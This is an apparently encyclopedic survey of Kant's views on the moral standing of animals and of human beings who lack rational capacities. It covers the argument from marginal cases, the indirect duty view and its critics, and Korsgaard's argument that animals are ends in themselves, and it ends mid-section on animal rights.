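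The table shows who would count as an end in itself if we strictly required each capacity.

| Required capacity | The con man | The alien | A newborn | A sheep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting ends by reason | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Acting morally | Yes | No | No | No |
| A good will | No | No | No | No |

### Human beings who lack the capacity

Hardly anyone believes that we may use newborns as we please. Critics of Kant turn this into an argument, which philosophers call the argument from marginal cases (an unhappy name for an argument about babies and disabled people). It begins with three claims:

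1. A being is an end in itself only if it has rational nature.
2. Some human beings do not have rational nature.
3. Those human beings are ends in themselves.

These claims cannot all be true. If we accept the second and third, we have to give up the first, and then a sheep's lack of reason doesn't show that it is a mere thing.

The argument does not prove that the sheep is an end in itself. We would need to show that the sheep shares whatever gives these human beings their standing, which may differ from one human being to another. Newborns and people with profound intellectual disabilities can suffer, as sheep can. Someone in a permanent vegetative state, who wakes and sleeps but shows no awareness, probably cannot suffer, and an early embryo cannot. So anyone who thinks that embryos are ends in themselves must base their standing on something other than sentience, and sheep may not have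 it.

Kant seems to accept the third claim. Patrick Kain, in *Duties regarding animals* (2010), quotes Kant as saying that every human being has "a legitimate claim to respect from his fellow human ..." (6:462). Kant also calls small children persons, though Wood notes that he never explains why. He says that a pregnant woman who kills herself also murders her child (6:422), yet elsewhere he offers an argument that the state need not regard the killing of an illegitimate newborn as a violation of anyone's rights (6:336). Wood thinks that Kant had other purposes in both passages and held no clear view about the unborn. Susan Shell, in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, suggests that Kant may have denied full moral standing even to newborns, because on her reading human beings acquire it along with moral reasoning.

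One could save Kant's test by rejecting the third claim, but Rawls was unwilling to do so. Samuel Kahn, in *The problem of the Kantian line*, quotes him as taking it to be obvious that we have duties towards all human beings, however severely disabled. Rawls conceded that he might have to give up his own theory of justice if it could not accommodate such duties. Philosophers no longer all accept that we have these duties, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes an intense debate about the question.

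Kahn comes close to rejecting the claim. He says that people with profound intellectual disabilities do not warrant the respect we owe to rational beings, though he thinks we have other moral reasons to treat them well. He also points out that, on Kant's account, beings that fail the test have no duties. If children are not persons, we do not wrong them by using them for target practice, and they do no wrong if they use us for it. Kahn therefore wants respect and responsibility to go together, and he criticises Kantians who extend one without the other.

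### Potential

Newborns can't reason yet, but most will. Herman suggests that we might see an infant as someone whose inability "will be overcome in the passage of time". Kahn compares a child to an oyster that is a month from yielding its pearl and already more valuable than one a farmer has just started to cultivate.

Sebo replies with Peter Singer's example of a prince, who is a potential king but doesn't yet have a king's rights. Kahn's oyster example does little to answer this, because the oyster has only a price, and we value it for the pearl. A child's potential gives us grounds for helping her develop reason, but it doesn't show that we can already wrong her.

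Potential also picks out the wrong beings. An embryo usually has it, but a person with a profound lifelong disability or advanced dementia does not. For dementia, Kahn appeals instead to the person's past. Suppose you promise to take care of your grandmother, but stop visiting once she no longer recognises you, and she dies of thirst and hunger. He argues that you have wronged the person she used to be by disregarding her interests. Perhaps you have, but this seems to leave out the woman she is now. The argument also doesn't cover someone who has never been able to reason.

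### Membership of a rational kind

Other philosophers argue that human beings are rational by nature, so every human being belongs to a rational kind, even one who cannot reason. Wood thinks this makes no more sense than calling children adults because the mature members of their species are adults. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, also rejects this "nature-of-the-kind" argument and concludes that no appeal to a shared human form of life gives all human beings a higher standing than any animal.

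Kahn tests the argument by imagining a mouse that can reason and discuss its moral duties. It isn't in the nature of mice to reason, so if moral standing depended on the nature of one's kind, this mouse would have no standing. A defender could answer that a being qualifies either through its own reason or through its kind. But the defender would then need to explain why kind matters at all, and why the relevant kind is the species rather than a broader or narrower group. Reason is not typical of animals in general, or of people with profound intellectual disabilities.

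The example of the mouse is a weaker objection to Kain's defence of Kant, because that defence doesn't depend on what is typical of a species. Kain argues that Kant's biology, psychology and account of the origin of freedom gave Kant a principled basis for including all human beings. Kant saw our rational capacities as predispositions, which belong to a human being's original make-up even if they never develop. On this view the second claim in the argument is false, because every human being has rational nature in at least an undeveloped form.

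This is more persuasive as an account of what Kant believed than as a reason to agree with him. Some babies are born without most of the brain, and nothing in their bodies could develop into reason. Kant might say that the predisposition does not lie in anything we can observe, since he thinks we cannot conceive how a physical process could produce a free being (6:280). But *Are human embryos Kantian persons?* uses the same idea to argue against the claim that embryos are persons. If we cannot understand the origin of a person as a physical event, we cannot show that conception creates one.

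### Reason as the form of a whole life

Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of Fellow Creatures*, which summarises her 2018 book on animals, objects to the way the argument divides up human beings. An infant, she says, is not a kind of being but a being at a certain stage of life. A person with dementia is a defective rational being, not a non-rational one, just as a car that won't start is still a car. A sheep can function well without reason, but a human being can't, because reason is how human beings function. On her view, standing belongs to the subject of a whole life, who has it "atemporally" and not just during the rational years. So we would wrong the same person by mistreating her in her cradle or in her last illness.

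Korsgaard isn't trying to keep animals out. She thinks that they have moral standing and that this is a bad argument for it.

Wood criticises a similar view, that a human being has the same standing at every stage of life because she is the same being throughout. A child who dies at three never becomes rational, so on that view she was never a person. Worse, anyone could ensure that a baby had never been a person by killing it. Korsgaard can avoid this result, because the dead child was still a human being with a rational form of life. But she has to assume, contrary to Wood, that a form of life can make someone a rational being even if they never acquire the capacity to reason.

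Sebo (2019), reviewing Korsgaard's book, denies that human beings without reason must be functioning badly. He thinks they can flourish by a standard of their own if they have the right support. He also argues that the stages of a life can have moral standing, as well as the life as a whole, much as two people who act together have rights as a pair without losing their rights as individuals.

The more damaging objection in his review would apply even if Korsgaard's whole account of human life were right. A person whose form of life is rational may still be unable to join others in making moral laws. If moral standing requires that ability, calling her a rational being doesn't give her standing, and if it doesn't, lacking the ability doesn't count against a sheep.

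### Respect for fragments of reason

Wood accepts that infants are not persons in the strict sense, because they are not yet rational and responsible. But in a 1998 paper that Kahn quotes, he says that we must respect reason not only in persons but also wherever we find "fragments of it or necessary conditions of it." Someone disrespects reason if they stunt its development in a child or don't care whether an injured adult recovers it.

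Wood calls small children "persons in the extended sense". They have the same right not to be killed as other persons, and we must give their interests the same consideration, though we may make decisions for them. He generally draws the line at birth. He argues that giving a fetus this standing would require taking control of a pregnant woman's body, which would show gross disrespect for reason in her. He says the same of an embryo in a laboratory if treating it as a person would mean forcing some woman to carry it. This is a reasonable account of what the law should do but an odd account of moral standing, because whether a being counts for its own sake shouldn't depend on how much respecting it would burden someone else.

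Wood applies the same approach to animals. They are not rational, but many are sentient, have purposes and care about things, and he regards these capacities as "fragments, and analogues of rational nature". The way we treat a sheep can therefore express respect or disrespect for reason. So Wood concedes to his opponents that a being's lack of reason does not exclude it from moral concern, but he still derives all of that concern from the worth of reason.

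Kahn objects that oxygen is also a necessary condition of reason, at least as we know it, and nobody thinks we should respect oxygen. He admits that Wood could answer this by appealing to fragments of reason rather than its conditions. But respecting reason does not obviously commit anyone to respecting its fragments, any more than respecting a novel commits one to respecting the alphabet. The capacity for pain may well be an ingredient of a rational life, but a sheep's pain seems to matter because it hurts the sheep, not because of any such link to reason.

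### Bodily suffering

In his 2005 paper, Sebo argues that Kant's test gives the wrong results even for ordinary adults. If only rational nature is an end in itself, our direct duties concern only a person's reason, and the body matters only as far as reason needs it. You need your head to reason but not your arm, and an anaesthetic stops you reasoning for a few hours. Sebo concludes that, on this view, we would have a direct duty not to anaesthetise patients before surgery, but only an indirect duty not to amputate their limbs against their will. The body doesn't gain moral standing by housing reason, any more than a dog gains it by living in the same building as a person.

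A Kantian can reply that the end in itself is the whole person, not just one of his faculties. Taking his arm against his will overrides his choice. Under the Formula of Humanity, we should also further his ends, which normally include keeping his arms and avoiding pain. This reply addresses the amputation case, but it makes the patient's pain matter only because the pain conflicts with ends he has set.

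Sebo objects that although reason may be the source of our duty not to hurt people, the object of that duty is their ordinary, animal desire not to be hurt. Kant himself says that we must promote other people's happiness, which he describes as satisfaction with what nature gives us, and this does not require a capacity for morality. Sebo argues that if we must respect a person's desire not to be hurt, we must also respect a sheep's. A Kantian could insist that the desire counts only when a rational being has made it one of his ends. But a newborn with colic has not set any ends, and it is hard to believe that her pain doesn't yet matter for her own sake.

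## Kant's claim that we have duties regarding animals but none to them

Kant classed animals as things, but he did not think we may treat them however we like. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he condemns cruelty to animals and asks us to be grateful to an old dog. He reconciles this with classing animals as things by distinguishing duties *regarding* a being, which concern it, from duties *to* a being, which we owe to it. We have duties regarding the dog, but we owe them to human beings, chiefly ourselves. Philosophers call this the indirect duty view.

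Müller (2022), in *Kantianism for Animals*, finds earlier versions of Kant's view in the Stoics, Maimonides and Thomas Aquinas, who thought that we owe it to other people or to God to treat animals with sympathy. Kant held instead that each of us owes it to himself.

### The argument from constraint

Kant's argument (6:442–443) runs roughly as follows:

1. To have a duty to a being is to be morally constrained by that being's will.
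2. Only a person can constrain us in this way, and it must be a person we can meet in experience.
3. Human beings are the only persons we meet in experience.
4. So we have duties only to human beings.
5. It is nevertheless wrong to treat animals cruelly.
6. So someone who treats an animal cruelly violates a duty to a human being, namely himself.

A debt illustrates the first premise. If I owe you money, you can insist on payment or cancel the debt, so what I must do depends on your will. A dog can't hold me to an obligation or release me from one. Baranzke (2004), in *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant*, explains that for Kant only a being that can have obligations can impose them, which is why the second premise mentions persons.

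Kant holds that we can have duties only to persons we meet in experience, so we have none to God. He thinks religion, too, is a duty to ourselves, and he discusses it right after animals. Baranzke takes this as evidence that Kant did not consider the treatment of animals trivial.

The first five steps show only that we owe the duty to some human being. For the sixth step, that we owe it to ourselves, Kant needs a further reason, and the one he gives is the effect of cruelty on the person who is cruel.

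Kant calls the mistake of thinking that we owe something to a dog an "amphiboly", a term he had used in the *Critique of Pure Reason* for confusing objects of pure understanding with appearances. In *Kant's Treatment of Animals*, Alexander Broadie and Elizabeth Pybus apply this technical meaning to the passage on animals. Müller prefers a simpler reading, on which someone who feels that he owes his old dog a comfortable retirement is right about what he should do but wrong about whom he owes it to. The feeling will probably persist even after he learns of his mistake, much as a stick in water still looks bent when we know it is straight.

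Kant thought that without duties to oneself there would be no duties at all (6:417). He says I can recognise that I am bound to other people only because the law that binds me comes from my own practical reason.

### What cruelty does to the cruel

Kant says that violent and cruel treatment of animals dulls a person's "shared feeling of their suffering" (6:443), and so weakens and gradually uproots a natural predisposition that is very useful to morality in our relations with other people. In his lectures on ethics he makes the cruder claim that people who are cruel to animals also become hard towards human beings. He illustrates it with William Hogarth's *Four Stages of Cruelty* (1751), a series of engravings in which a boy who torments a dog grows up to commit murder.

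Some evidence supports the cruder claim that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people. Cholbi (2014), in *A Direct Kantian Duty to Animals*, cites research in which cruelty to animals, especially by children and adolescents, predicted later violence and crime. But a violent temperament might cause both, and Kant's argument requires that cruelty to animals itself make people more likely to harm others.

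Müller argues that Kant's published argument does not depend on cruelty to animals leading to cruelty to people. On this reading, we have a duty to keep ourselves in good moral condition, which includes sympathy, even if we never need that sympathy to treat someone rightly. A lifeguard similarly has a duty to stay fit, even in a summer when nobody needs rescuing.

Kant and present-day animal ethicists use the word "indirect" differently, which causes confusion. As Müller explains, animal ethicists call a duty indirect if we owe it to someone other than its main beneficiary. A babysitter who has promised to look after a child owes that care to the parents, although the child benefits. Kant usually uses the term for something that is not itself a duty but happens to be a means of fulfilling one. Timmermann (2005), in *When the Tail Wags the Dog*, gives the example of a debt that I can repay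 only by cheque. I have an indirect duty to write the cheque, but there is nothing morally good about writing cheques as such.

The duty to be kind to the dog is indirect in both senses. In a 2000 article defending Kant's account, Lara Denis calls our duties regarding animals "genuine, well-grounded Kantian duties". Timmermann thinks that she has misunderstood Kant's notion of these duties, and that they are duties "only in a manner of speaking". If he is right, looking after the dog is morally good because the owner is taking care of his own character.

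### What Kant forbids and permits

Kant's practical advice about animals takes up only a few pages, some in the *Metaphysics of Morals* and some in his students' lecture notes, which he never authorised. Camenzind (2021), in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*, compared the surviving notes on this topic and found that they agree closely.

| Practice | Kant's verdict |
|---|---|
| Slaughter | Permitted if quick and painless |
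| Work | Permitted if it does not strain the animal beyond its capacities |
| Painful experiments | Wrong for mere speculation, when the end could be achieved without them; permitted for a good purpose |
| Killing for sport | Wrong |
| Old horses and dogs | Their owner should be grateful, as if they belonged to the household |

Kant also praised the philosopher Leibniz for putting a small worm back on its leaf after studying it, so that it would come to no harm.

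In his lectures (27:459), Kant says that a dog that has served its master long and faithfully deserves a reward, by analogy with human service. In Kant's view, a master who shoots the dog when it can no longer work violates no duty to it, because the dog "cannot judge", but he acts inhumanly and so damages the humanity he owes to other people. Kant seems to want to hold views that are hard to combine: the dog's service makes a reward fitting, yet the dog has no claim to it, and a master who withholds it wrongs only human beings.

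Some of Kant's defenders stress how much he asks of us in our treatment of animals. Denis observes that he gives us duties regarding even insects, which a utilitarian would ignore if they felt nothing. Matthew Altman argues that the implications of Kant's position do not contradict those of animal rights and animal welfare theories. Kain admits that Kant can seem to show no more concern for an animal than for the turnspit on which we might roast it, but he doubts that Kant's theory demands much less regard for animals than its rivals do.

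Camenzind thinks these defenders exaggerate. He grants that Kant was progressive for his time, and that Kant's call for gratitude to old horses and dogs went further than any current welfare law. But Tom Regan's theory of animal rights rules out even painless slaughter, which Kant allows. A utilitarian such as Peter Singer would agree with Kant that an experiment must have a worthwhile purpose and cause no unnecessary pain, but would also weigh the animals' suffering against the expected benefit. Kant doesn't require this, so an experiment could meet his conditions even if the animals lost far more than anyone gained. Camenzind also points to recent evidence that insects may be sentient, in which case utilitarians would have to consider them too.

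Camenzind's more basic objection is that Kant's theory gives animals' interests no weight of their own, however much animals benefit from it. Altman writes that human interests do not automatically trump animal interests. Camenzind replies that this is misleading, because it suggests that Kant weighs the two against each other.

### Is the view incoherent?

Broadie and Pybus accuse Kant of excluding animals from morality and then bringing them back in indirectly. They take him to argue that if we use animals as means, we will end up using human beings as means. But on his account animals are things, and things are precisely what we should use as means. Broadie and Pybus argue that he cannot treat animals as a special case, because the only morally relevant feature that could set them apart from other things is rationality, and he denies that they have it. If using animals as means leads us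 to use people as means, then using any other thing, such as a hammer, should too, and Kant would have to forbid it.

This objection fails. Kant warns against cruelty to animals, not against using them, and in the same passage he lets us put them to work and kill them for food. He can also explain why animals differ from hammers. Animals suffer and we feel some of their suffering with them, so hurting them can dull our sympathy in a way that hammering nails does not. This difference matters to Kant's argument even if it gives animals no moral standing. Broadie and Pybus themselves give a similar example. I have a duty not to damage a book someone lends me, but I have no such duty with a book of my own. The difference between the two books matters morally, although neither is rational.

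Broadie and Pybus's second, better objection is that Kant's duties are supposed to rest on reason, but this one rests only on a fact about human psychology, that cruelty to animals makes us less sympathetic. Kant also doesn't try to derive the duty from his test of universal law. Broadie and Pybus think he could not, because there is no contradiction in willing that everyone treat animals as if they could not suffer.

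Kant gives a partial answer in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:217), where he says that we must often look to human nature, which we know only from experience, to see what universal moral principles require of us. Every rational being that can lose its moral capacities could have a duty to maintain them, and human beings could then learn from experience that cruelty is one way of losing them. But this makes the prohibition of cruelty depend on what we learn from experience.

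### The torturer who is kind to people

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick suggested that a view like Kant's would permit cruelty to animals by someone who kept the line between animals and people firmly in mind, because that person's cruelty would never extend to people. This is a serious problem for the argument in Kant's lectures.

The complaint that Kant relies on doubtful psychology is less serious against his published argument than against his lectures. Suppose a man tortures dogs every weekend but is always decent to his neighbours. He has still blunted his sympathy, and so has violated his duty to himself. Camenzind therefore thinks the complaint applies only to the lectures.

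That seems too generous to Kant, who still gives a psychological reason in the published book. He says that we must refrain from cruelty *because* it dulls our sympathy. We can therefore change the example so that the man was born with no sympathy to dull, or so that torturing dogs leaves his sympathy unchanged. Wood, whom Timmermann quotes, imagines an even more awkward case, in which torturing animals makes us much kinder to people, perhaps by giving us an outlet for our aggression. Kant's argument would then apparently imply that we have a duty to torture puppies and kittens.

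Baranzke defends Kant against these objections. She agrees that the argument from dulled sympathy is weak, and for the same reason, because it would give us no reason to avoid cruelty to animals if someone proved that such cruelty had no effect on how we treat people. But she thinks Kant had a stronger argument, which she finds in how he arranged the book. A perfect duty forbids particular acts, whereas an imperfect duty, such as the duty to improve one's own character, requires us to adopt an end and leaves us latitude in pursuing it. Kant puts the ban on cruelty among the perfect duties to oneself, so Baranzke concludes that cruelty violates the dignity of humanity in the cruel person, whatever it does to his character afterwards.

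This would explain why the man without sympathy does wrong. But the paragraph's position is weak evidence against the reason Kant gives in it. It is also hard to see why torturing a dog would be beneath a rational being's dignity if the dog's pain does not matter. Smashing rocks for fun hurts nobody, and few people would call it degrading.

### Whether the dog is the one we wrong

Cholbi's main objection would apply even if Kant's psychology were correct in every case. Kant holds that disregarding an animal's welfare is wrong because it misuses or damages our moral agency. Cholbi thinks this reverses the explanation, and that disregarding the animal's welfare misuses our moral agency because it wrongs the animal. The man who shoots his faithful dog may well become a harder person, but we would hardly think this worth worrying about unless there was already something wrong with what he did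 to the dog.

Baranzke replies that Kant treats human suffering in much the same way. He says that a human body cannot impose obligations any more than an animal can. He also says that we have no duty simply to feel other people's pain, only an indirect duty to cultivate compassion as a means to helping them (6:457). Her comparison is accurate but limited. She adds that when we help a human being we also respect the dignity of humanity in *him*, so we owe something to the person we help. The comparison does not explain why nothing corresponds to this in the case of a dog, which is what Kant's critics want to know.

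Timmermann concedes more to the critics, although Kahn lists him with Denis as a defender of the traditional view. He calls Kant's practical recommendations sensible but says that their foundations seem "morally inadequate, even offensive". In his own view, wilfully inflicted pain has direct moral weight, whether it comes from stepping on a person's toe or twisting a dog's tail. He still thinks that treating animals decently could be primarily a duty to oneself. A babysitter has a duty to the parents, but it is a duty to attend to the child's hunger, not theirs. Similarly, my duty could concern the dog's pain even if I owe that duty to myself.

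Timmermann admits that the babysitter comparison is imperfect, since the babysitter volunteered and the child will grow up to be a person. But it shows that the one whose suffering matters may not be the one to whom we owe the duty. Kant's original arguments still have a smaller role. Killing an old dog painlessly after ten years of service can't be wrong because of pain, but it may still be ungrateful, by analogy with how we treat people.

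This is a considerable improvement on Kant, because the torturer now does wrong by causing pain, whatever happens to his character. But it gives the dog only part of what moral standing involves, because the torturer still does not wrong the dog, even though its pain counts for its own sake.

### From "cannot oblige us" to "mere means"

Camenzind accepts that animals cannot impose obligations in Kant's sense but denies that this makes them mere means. He compares their position to that of children, servants and women in Kant's political philosophy, who are "passive citizens" (Camenzind thinks Kant deserves criticism for including women and servants). Passive citizens have no part in making the laws, but the laws still protect them. So the fact that only some people make the laws does not imply that the others exist for the lawmakers' use.

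A Kantian will answer that the laws protect passive citizens because they are human beings, and so persons. The comparison therefore gives us no positive reason to protect animals, but Camenzind's objection doesn't require one. The argument from constraint describes how autonomous beings relate to one another, and Kant needs a separate argument to show that everything else has value only as a means. Camenzind looks for one in the *Groundwork*'s search for something of absolute worth and finds that Kant again asserts the claim without arguing for it.

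Other critics reject a step in the argument from constraint. Korsgaard denies the second premise, arguing that animals can bind us through the animal nature we share with them. Wood denies the last step's assumption that we must owe every duty to some person, because he thinks we can fail to respect reason by mistreating a being that has only fragments of it.

### Cholbi's duty to promote animal welfare

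Cholbi in effect rejects the first premise. He thinks an animal's welfare can give us a duty to that animal, even though the animal has no will that could constrain us.

Cholbi starts from Kant's theory of value, which holds that a good will is good unconditionally and everything else is good only if it stands in the right relation to a good will. Courage, for example, makes a murderer worse, and an impartial spectator takes no pleasure in the happiness of the wicked. Kant assumes that every good is of one kind or the other, but Cholbi argues that animal welfare is neither. When a cheetah hunts gazelles and defends its territory, its life goes well, and nobody's good or bad will makes this any more or less good. He compares asking how the cheetah's welfare depends on a good will to asking whether Paris is north or south of a sea on the moon.

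Cholbi concludes that if animal welfare is good in this independent way and worth choosing for its own sake, it is an end in itself. He then has to give up Kant's assumption that every end in itself has dignity, because animal welfare has what Kant calls a price, and we may trade some of it for more.

The resulting duty resembles our duty to help other people. We must make animal welfare one of our ends, but need not promote it at every opportunity. Cholbi would forbid us to make animals suffer for entertainment or to raise them for food in miserable conditions, though he does not require vegetarianism. We may not deceive, coerce or kill people to promote human happiness. Cholbi recognises no such limits for animals, so we may sterilise them or manage predator and prey numbers if animals do better overall as a result. We may also shoot a bear that attacks a child, because the child, unlike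 the bear's welfare, has dignity.

This may not be a duty *to* animals. Cholbi calls the animal's welfare an end in itself, not the animal, and his theory seems to allow someone to kill a contented old dog and raise a happier puppy in its place. He replies that a duty to one animal can give way to a greater good for another and still be a duty to the first. He also argues that if we neglect animal welfare, the animals are the only ones we could be wronging. The first reply is fair, but in the second he assumes that neglecting animal welfare must wrong somebody, when it might simply make the world worse.

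Cholbi also concedes that he has no positive argument for the duty. He can say only that moral agents ought to respond appropriately to what is good. Many people will find this acceptable, but it is unlikely to persuade a Kantian who thinks that all obligation comes from the rational will.

### Müller's single duty to others

Müller wants animals to matter in the same way and for the same reasons as human beings. He quotes the philosopher Mary Midgley, who thought it "devious" to condemn cruelty to humans on one ground and cruelty to animals on quite another. Cholbi, by contrast, proposes a separate duty concerning animals, with its own foundation and logic.

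Kant holds that morality requires each of us to adopt the happiness of others as an end. Müller keeps this duty but extends "others" to every being capable of happiness, which he understands broadly in terms of pleasant and unpleasant experience. On his view, caring for an old dog falls under the same duty as caring for an old neighbour, though the two will need different things.

To say this, Müller must also give up the first premise. He argues that I can have a duty to another being even if it has no authority to constrain me, because I impose the moral law on myself. Kant's remark about duties to oneself helps him here, because if the law that binds me comes from my own reason in every case, it is unclear why the other being needs a will of the right kind before I can owe it anything.

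A defender of Kant might say that a duty is owed to you, rather than merely concerning you, when it depends on your will. You can release me from a debt, for example, while a dog cannot release me from anything. But a newborn cannot either, and most of us think we owe her a good deal.

The duty to promote others' happiness creates a harder problem. In the *Groundwork*, Kant says that I must further another person's ends because that person is an end in himself. If this is the only reason for the duty, the duty does not extend to beings without rational nature. Müller therefore separates the basis of respect from the basis of moral concern and grounds our duties to others in the requirement to adopt their happiness as an end. His version of Kantianism works only if that requirement can be justified without appealing to rational nature.

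Müller also objects to Kant's view on grounds that do not depend on any of these premises. Kant wanted moral philosophy to strengthen our trust in ordinary moral feeling, but his theory implies that a man who feels he owes something to his dog should distrust that feeling.

### Kahn's rational animals

Kahn (2024), in *Kantian Ethics and our Duties to Nonhuman Animals*, keeps Kant's principles but rejects the third premise. He thinks some animals, probably including cows, pigs and chickens, are rational in the sense Kant requires, so we have duties to them just as we do to one another. He argues that they evolved under similar pressures to ours, have similar brains and often behave in similar ways. He adds that we should be suspicious of the belief that they aren't rational, because we benefit from it.

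One of Kahn's examples is an experiment in which dogs received electric shocks they could not escape. When the researchers later gave them shocks they could escape, the dogs did not try. Human beings can become helpless in the same way, and Kahn finds it hard to see how violations of autonomy could have this effect on a being that was not rational. But the dogs might have learned from experience that trying was useless. This would show intelligence in Korsgaard's sense, without showing that the dogs could ask themselves what they ought to do.

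If Kahn is right, animals must have duties as well as being owed them, because Kant does not allow one without the other. Kahn accepts this, and says that their duties would depend on their nature and that a rational predator need not be doing wrong when it hunts.

His solution changes less of Kant's theory than Cholbi's or Müller's, but it protects fewer animals. He doubts that insects are rational, and there may be many other animals that can suffer but cannot reason. We would still owe them nothing under Kant's argument.

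## Korsgaard's argument that animals are ends in themselves

Korsgaard agrees with Kant that the other animals are not rational, but she thinks we still have duties to them. Kant asked why each of us must regard himself as an end in himself, and concluded that rational beings are ends in themselves. Korsgaard thinks this conclusion is too narrow, because his argument covers every being for whom things can go well or badly from its own point of view. She first set this out at length in a 2004 lecture, returned to it in 2012, and gave the fullest version in a 2018 book that shares the lecture's title, *Fellow Creatures*.

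Korsgaard works from the Formula of Humanity because Kant's test of universal law is little help with animals. On her reading, an action passes that test if it would still achieve its purpose were everyone to do it. A false promise fails, because nobody would lend money on promises that everyone broke. Hunting passes, because a bullet kills a deer however many people hunt. But shooting people passes for the same reason, so she concludes that the problem is with the test. Even tricking an animal may pass. She imagines a vivisectionist who lures a former pet cat to the laboratory table by calling it for a treat, a trick that would probably still work on cats if everyone used it.

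### The regress argument for human beings

Suppose I decide to grow vegetables. Using this example, we can set out Korsgaard's version of Kant's argument as follows:

1. A rational being cannot decide to pursue an end without taking it to be good, in a sense that gives everyone some reason to support it.
2. My vegetable garden is not good in itself. It is good only for me, because I want it and expect to enjoy it.
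3. The fact that something is good for one person does not, in general, give anyone else a reason to care about it.
4. So if I treat my garden as good for everyone, I am claiming that what is good for me matters because I matter. In other words, I am claiming to be an end in myself.
5. Every other rational being makes this claim on the same ground, so I can't consistently make it for myself and reject it when others make it.

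When I plant a vegetable garden, I expect my neighbours not to walk over my seedlings without a good reason, and perhaps to lend me a spade. They don't have to like vegetables, and their reason to support me may be weak. In the first step of her argument, Korsgaard takes expectations like these to show that I regard my having the garden as good absolutely, and not just good for me. My claim has limits, because everyone else can make it too. If I can grow my vegetables only by stealing your water, my plan doesn't give you a reason to help.

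The second step reflects her view of value, which philosophers call constructivism. She holds that things have value because we value them, not because we discover values already in the world. She reads Kant as denying that we have any insight into which things, including rational beings, are valuable in themselves. So he has to show that we cannot make any choice without presupposing our own worth, and he can't simply argue that rationality is a precious property that people have and sheep lack.

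The name "regress argument" fits an earlier version better. Kahn (2023) illustrates it with a piece of chocolate. If I decide to eat the chocolate, I take eating it to be good, and we can ask what makes it good. My wanting it is not enough, since a man with gout may want red meat that will make him ill. So eating it must also contribute to my happiness. But my happiness is good only if I deserve it, which depends on my having a good will. Kahn explains that Korsgaard ended the regress there and then identified a good will with the capacity for rational choice, successfully exercised. Many readers doubt this identification, because a thing does not usually have the same value as a perfect example of it. Ending with rational choice also causes trouble when Korsgaard extends the argument to animals.

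### The extension to other animals

The argument so far leaves open what I claim matters about me. Kant thought it was my autonomy, my capacity to make laws for myself. Korsgaard tests this by asking how I would respect my own autonomy when I plant a garden. In choosing to grow vegetables, I commit myself to buying tools and knee pads, and to weeding later even on days when I don't feel like it. When I do these things, I respect my autonomy because I treat my earlier choice as a law.

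But I can't respect a choice I haven't yet made. When I first decided on the garden, my only reason for treating it as good absolutely was that it would be good for me. So Korsgaard concludes that I claim standing simply as a being for whom things can be good or bad. A sheep is also such a being, so I must regard it as an end in itself.

Korsgaard supports her argument by pointing out that much of what we pursue is good for us as animals, including food, sex, comfort and freedom from pain and fear. Some of our ends, such as doing philosophy, are open only to rational beings. But she thinks that even when we pursue these, we affirm the good of a creature that experiences and pursues its own good, as other animals do.

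Only rational beings have to claim standing, because only they ask whether their ends are worth pursuing. But the claim doesn't have to be only about rational beings, just as someone who votes for a law against murder can think it is also bad to murder people who can't vote.

Korsgaard's argument depends on what it means for something to be good or bad for a being. Riding the brakes is bad for a car only because people want the car to work. Being chased by a dog is bad for a sheep from the sheep's own point of view, so the sheep has a final good. Plants have no point of view, and Korsgaard does not rest her main argument on them. In her view, an animal "matters to itself" if it experiences and pursues its own good. It need not recognise itself in a mirror or think about its life, and she does not hold that pleasure and pain are the only things good or bad for it.

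Kahn distinguishes a weaker and a stronger form of the extension. In the weaker form, I treat my interest in avoiding suffering as important, so I must treat the same interest as important when a sow on a factory farm has it. In the stronger form, the self I confer value on is an animal self, so I must treat all animals as ends in themselves. Korsgaard seems to prefer the stronger form, and she needs it because the weaker one might show only that the sow's suffering is bad, which Timmermann already grants, and not that we wrong the sow by causing it.

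### Active and passive senses of "end in itself"

Kant would object that a sheep can't be an end in itself because it cannot make laws. Korsgaard replies that Kant used "end in itself" in two senses and assumed that they were equivalent. A being is an end in itself in the active sense if it can make laws for us, so that its choices can put us under an obligation, and in the passive sense if we must treat what is good for it as good absolutely. A shepherd is an end in itself in both senses, and a sheep only in the passive sense.

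Like Camenzind, Korsgaard appeals to Kant's passive citizens, who have no part in making the laws but, she argues, have claims under the laws that protect them. If only men can vote but they guarantee free speech to everyone, a woman has a claim on any man who tries to silence her, because he accepts the law's authority. Korsgaard thinks animals similarly have claims on us under moral laws that only rational beings can make.

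The distinction also affects what we owe to others. We must respect a shepherd's choices even when he chooses badly, but a sheep does not make the kind of choice that calls for this respect. According to Birch (2019), in *The place of animals in Kantian ethics*, Korsgaard denies in her 2018 book that we should treat animals by trying to mimic the respect we owe to autonomous beings. She thinks we must instead treat an animal in a way that is consistent with its good.

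### The reciprocity argument and Hume's weaker species

Korsgaard classes Kant's argument that we have duties only to human beings as a "reciprocity argument". According to such arguments, we have duties, or at least duties of justice, only to beings who can stand in mutual relations with us. Promises make the idea attractive. If I promise to meet you for lunch and you accept, we make a law together that I can't change without your agreement, and I can't make a law in this way with a sheep.

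A cruder version treats morality as a bargain in which I restrain myself if you do too, but it can't explain why we have a duty to keep the bargain.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume offered a version based on power. He imagined a rational species living among us that was so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. Hume thought we ought to treat these creatures gently but would owe them no justice. In his view, rules of justice exist because they are useful to everyone concerned, and we would gain nothing by following them with creatures who could not harm us. He added that this is "plainly the situation of men, with regard to animals".

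Hume's creatures are rational, so his argument would deny justice even to beings whom Kant counts as persons. Korsgaard imagines a small group of people who control the only weapon that can blow up certain major cities. They gain nothing by cooperating with the rest of us, so on Hume's argument they would owe us no justice. Kant's version avoids this result because it concerns everyone's freedom rather than their advantage, so the armed group can't claim rights of its own unless it upholds other people's.

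Korsgaard uses Kant's own theory of obligation to answer his version of the objection. Kant holds that the moral law comes from my own reason, so even another person's will can obligate me only because I have already willed that I should respect that person's choices. If I have also willed that every being with a final good is an end in itself, then animals "can obligate us through their natures", although not through their wills.

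Korsgaard's answer to Kant is a good one, but it depends entirely on her extension of the regress argument. On her own theory, a sheep's nature can't obligate me unless I have committed myself to a law that protects sheep.

### Who owns the earth

Korsgaard uses a similar argument to defend legal rights for animals. Kant thought that a right entitles you to use force, or to have the state use it for you, and that only protecting freedom can justify force. Other animals don't choose their own way of life, so they seem to lack the freedom that rights protect. Kant also assumed that people could own animals.

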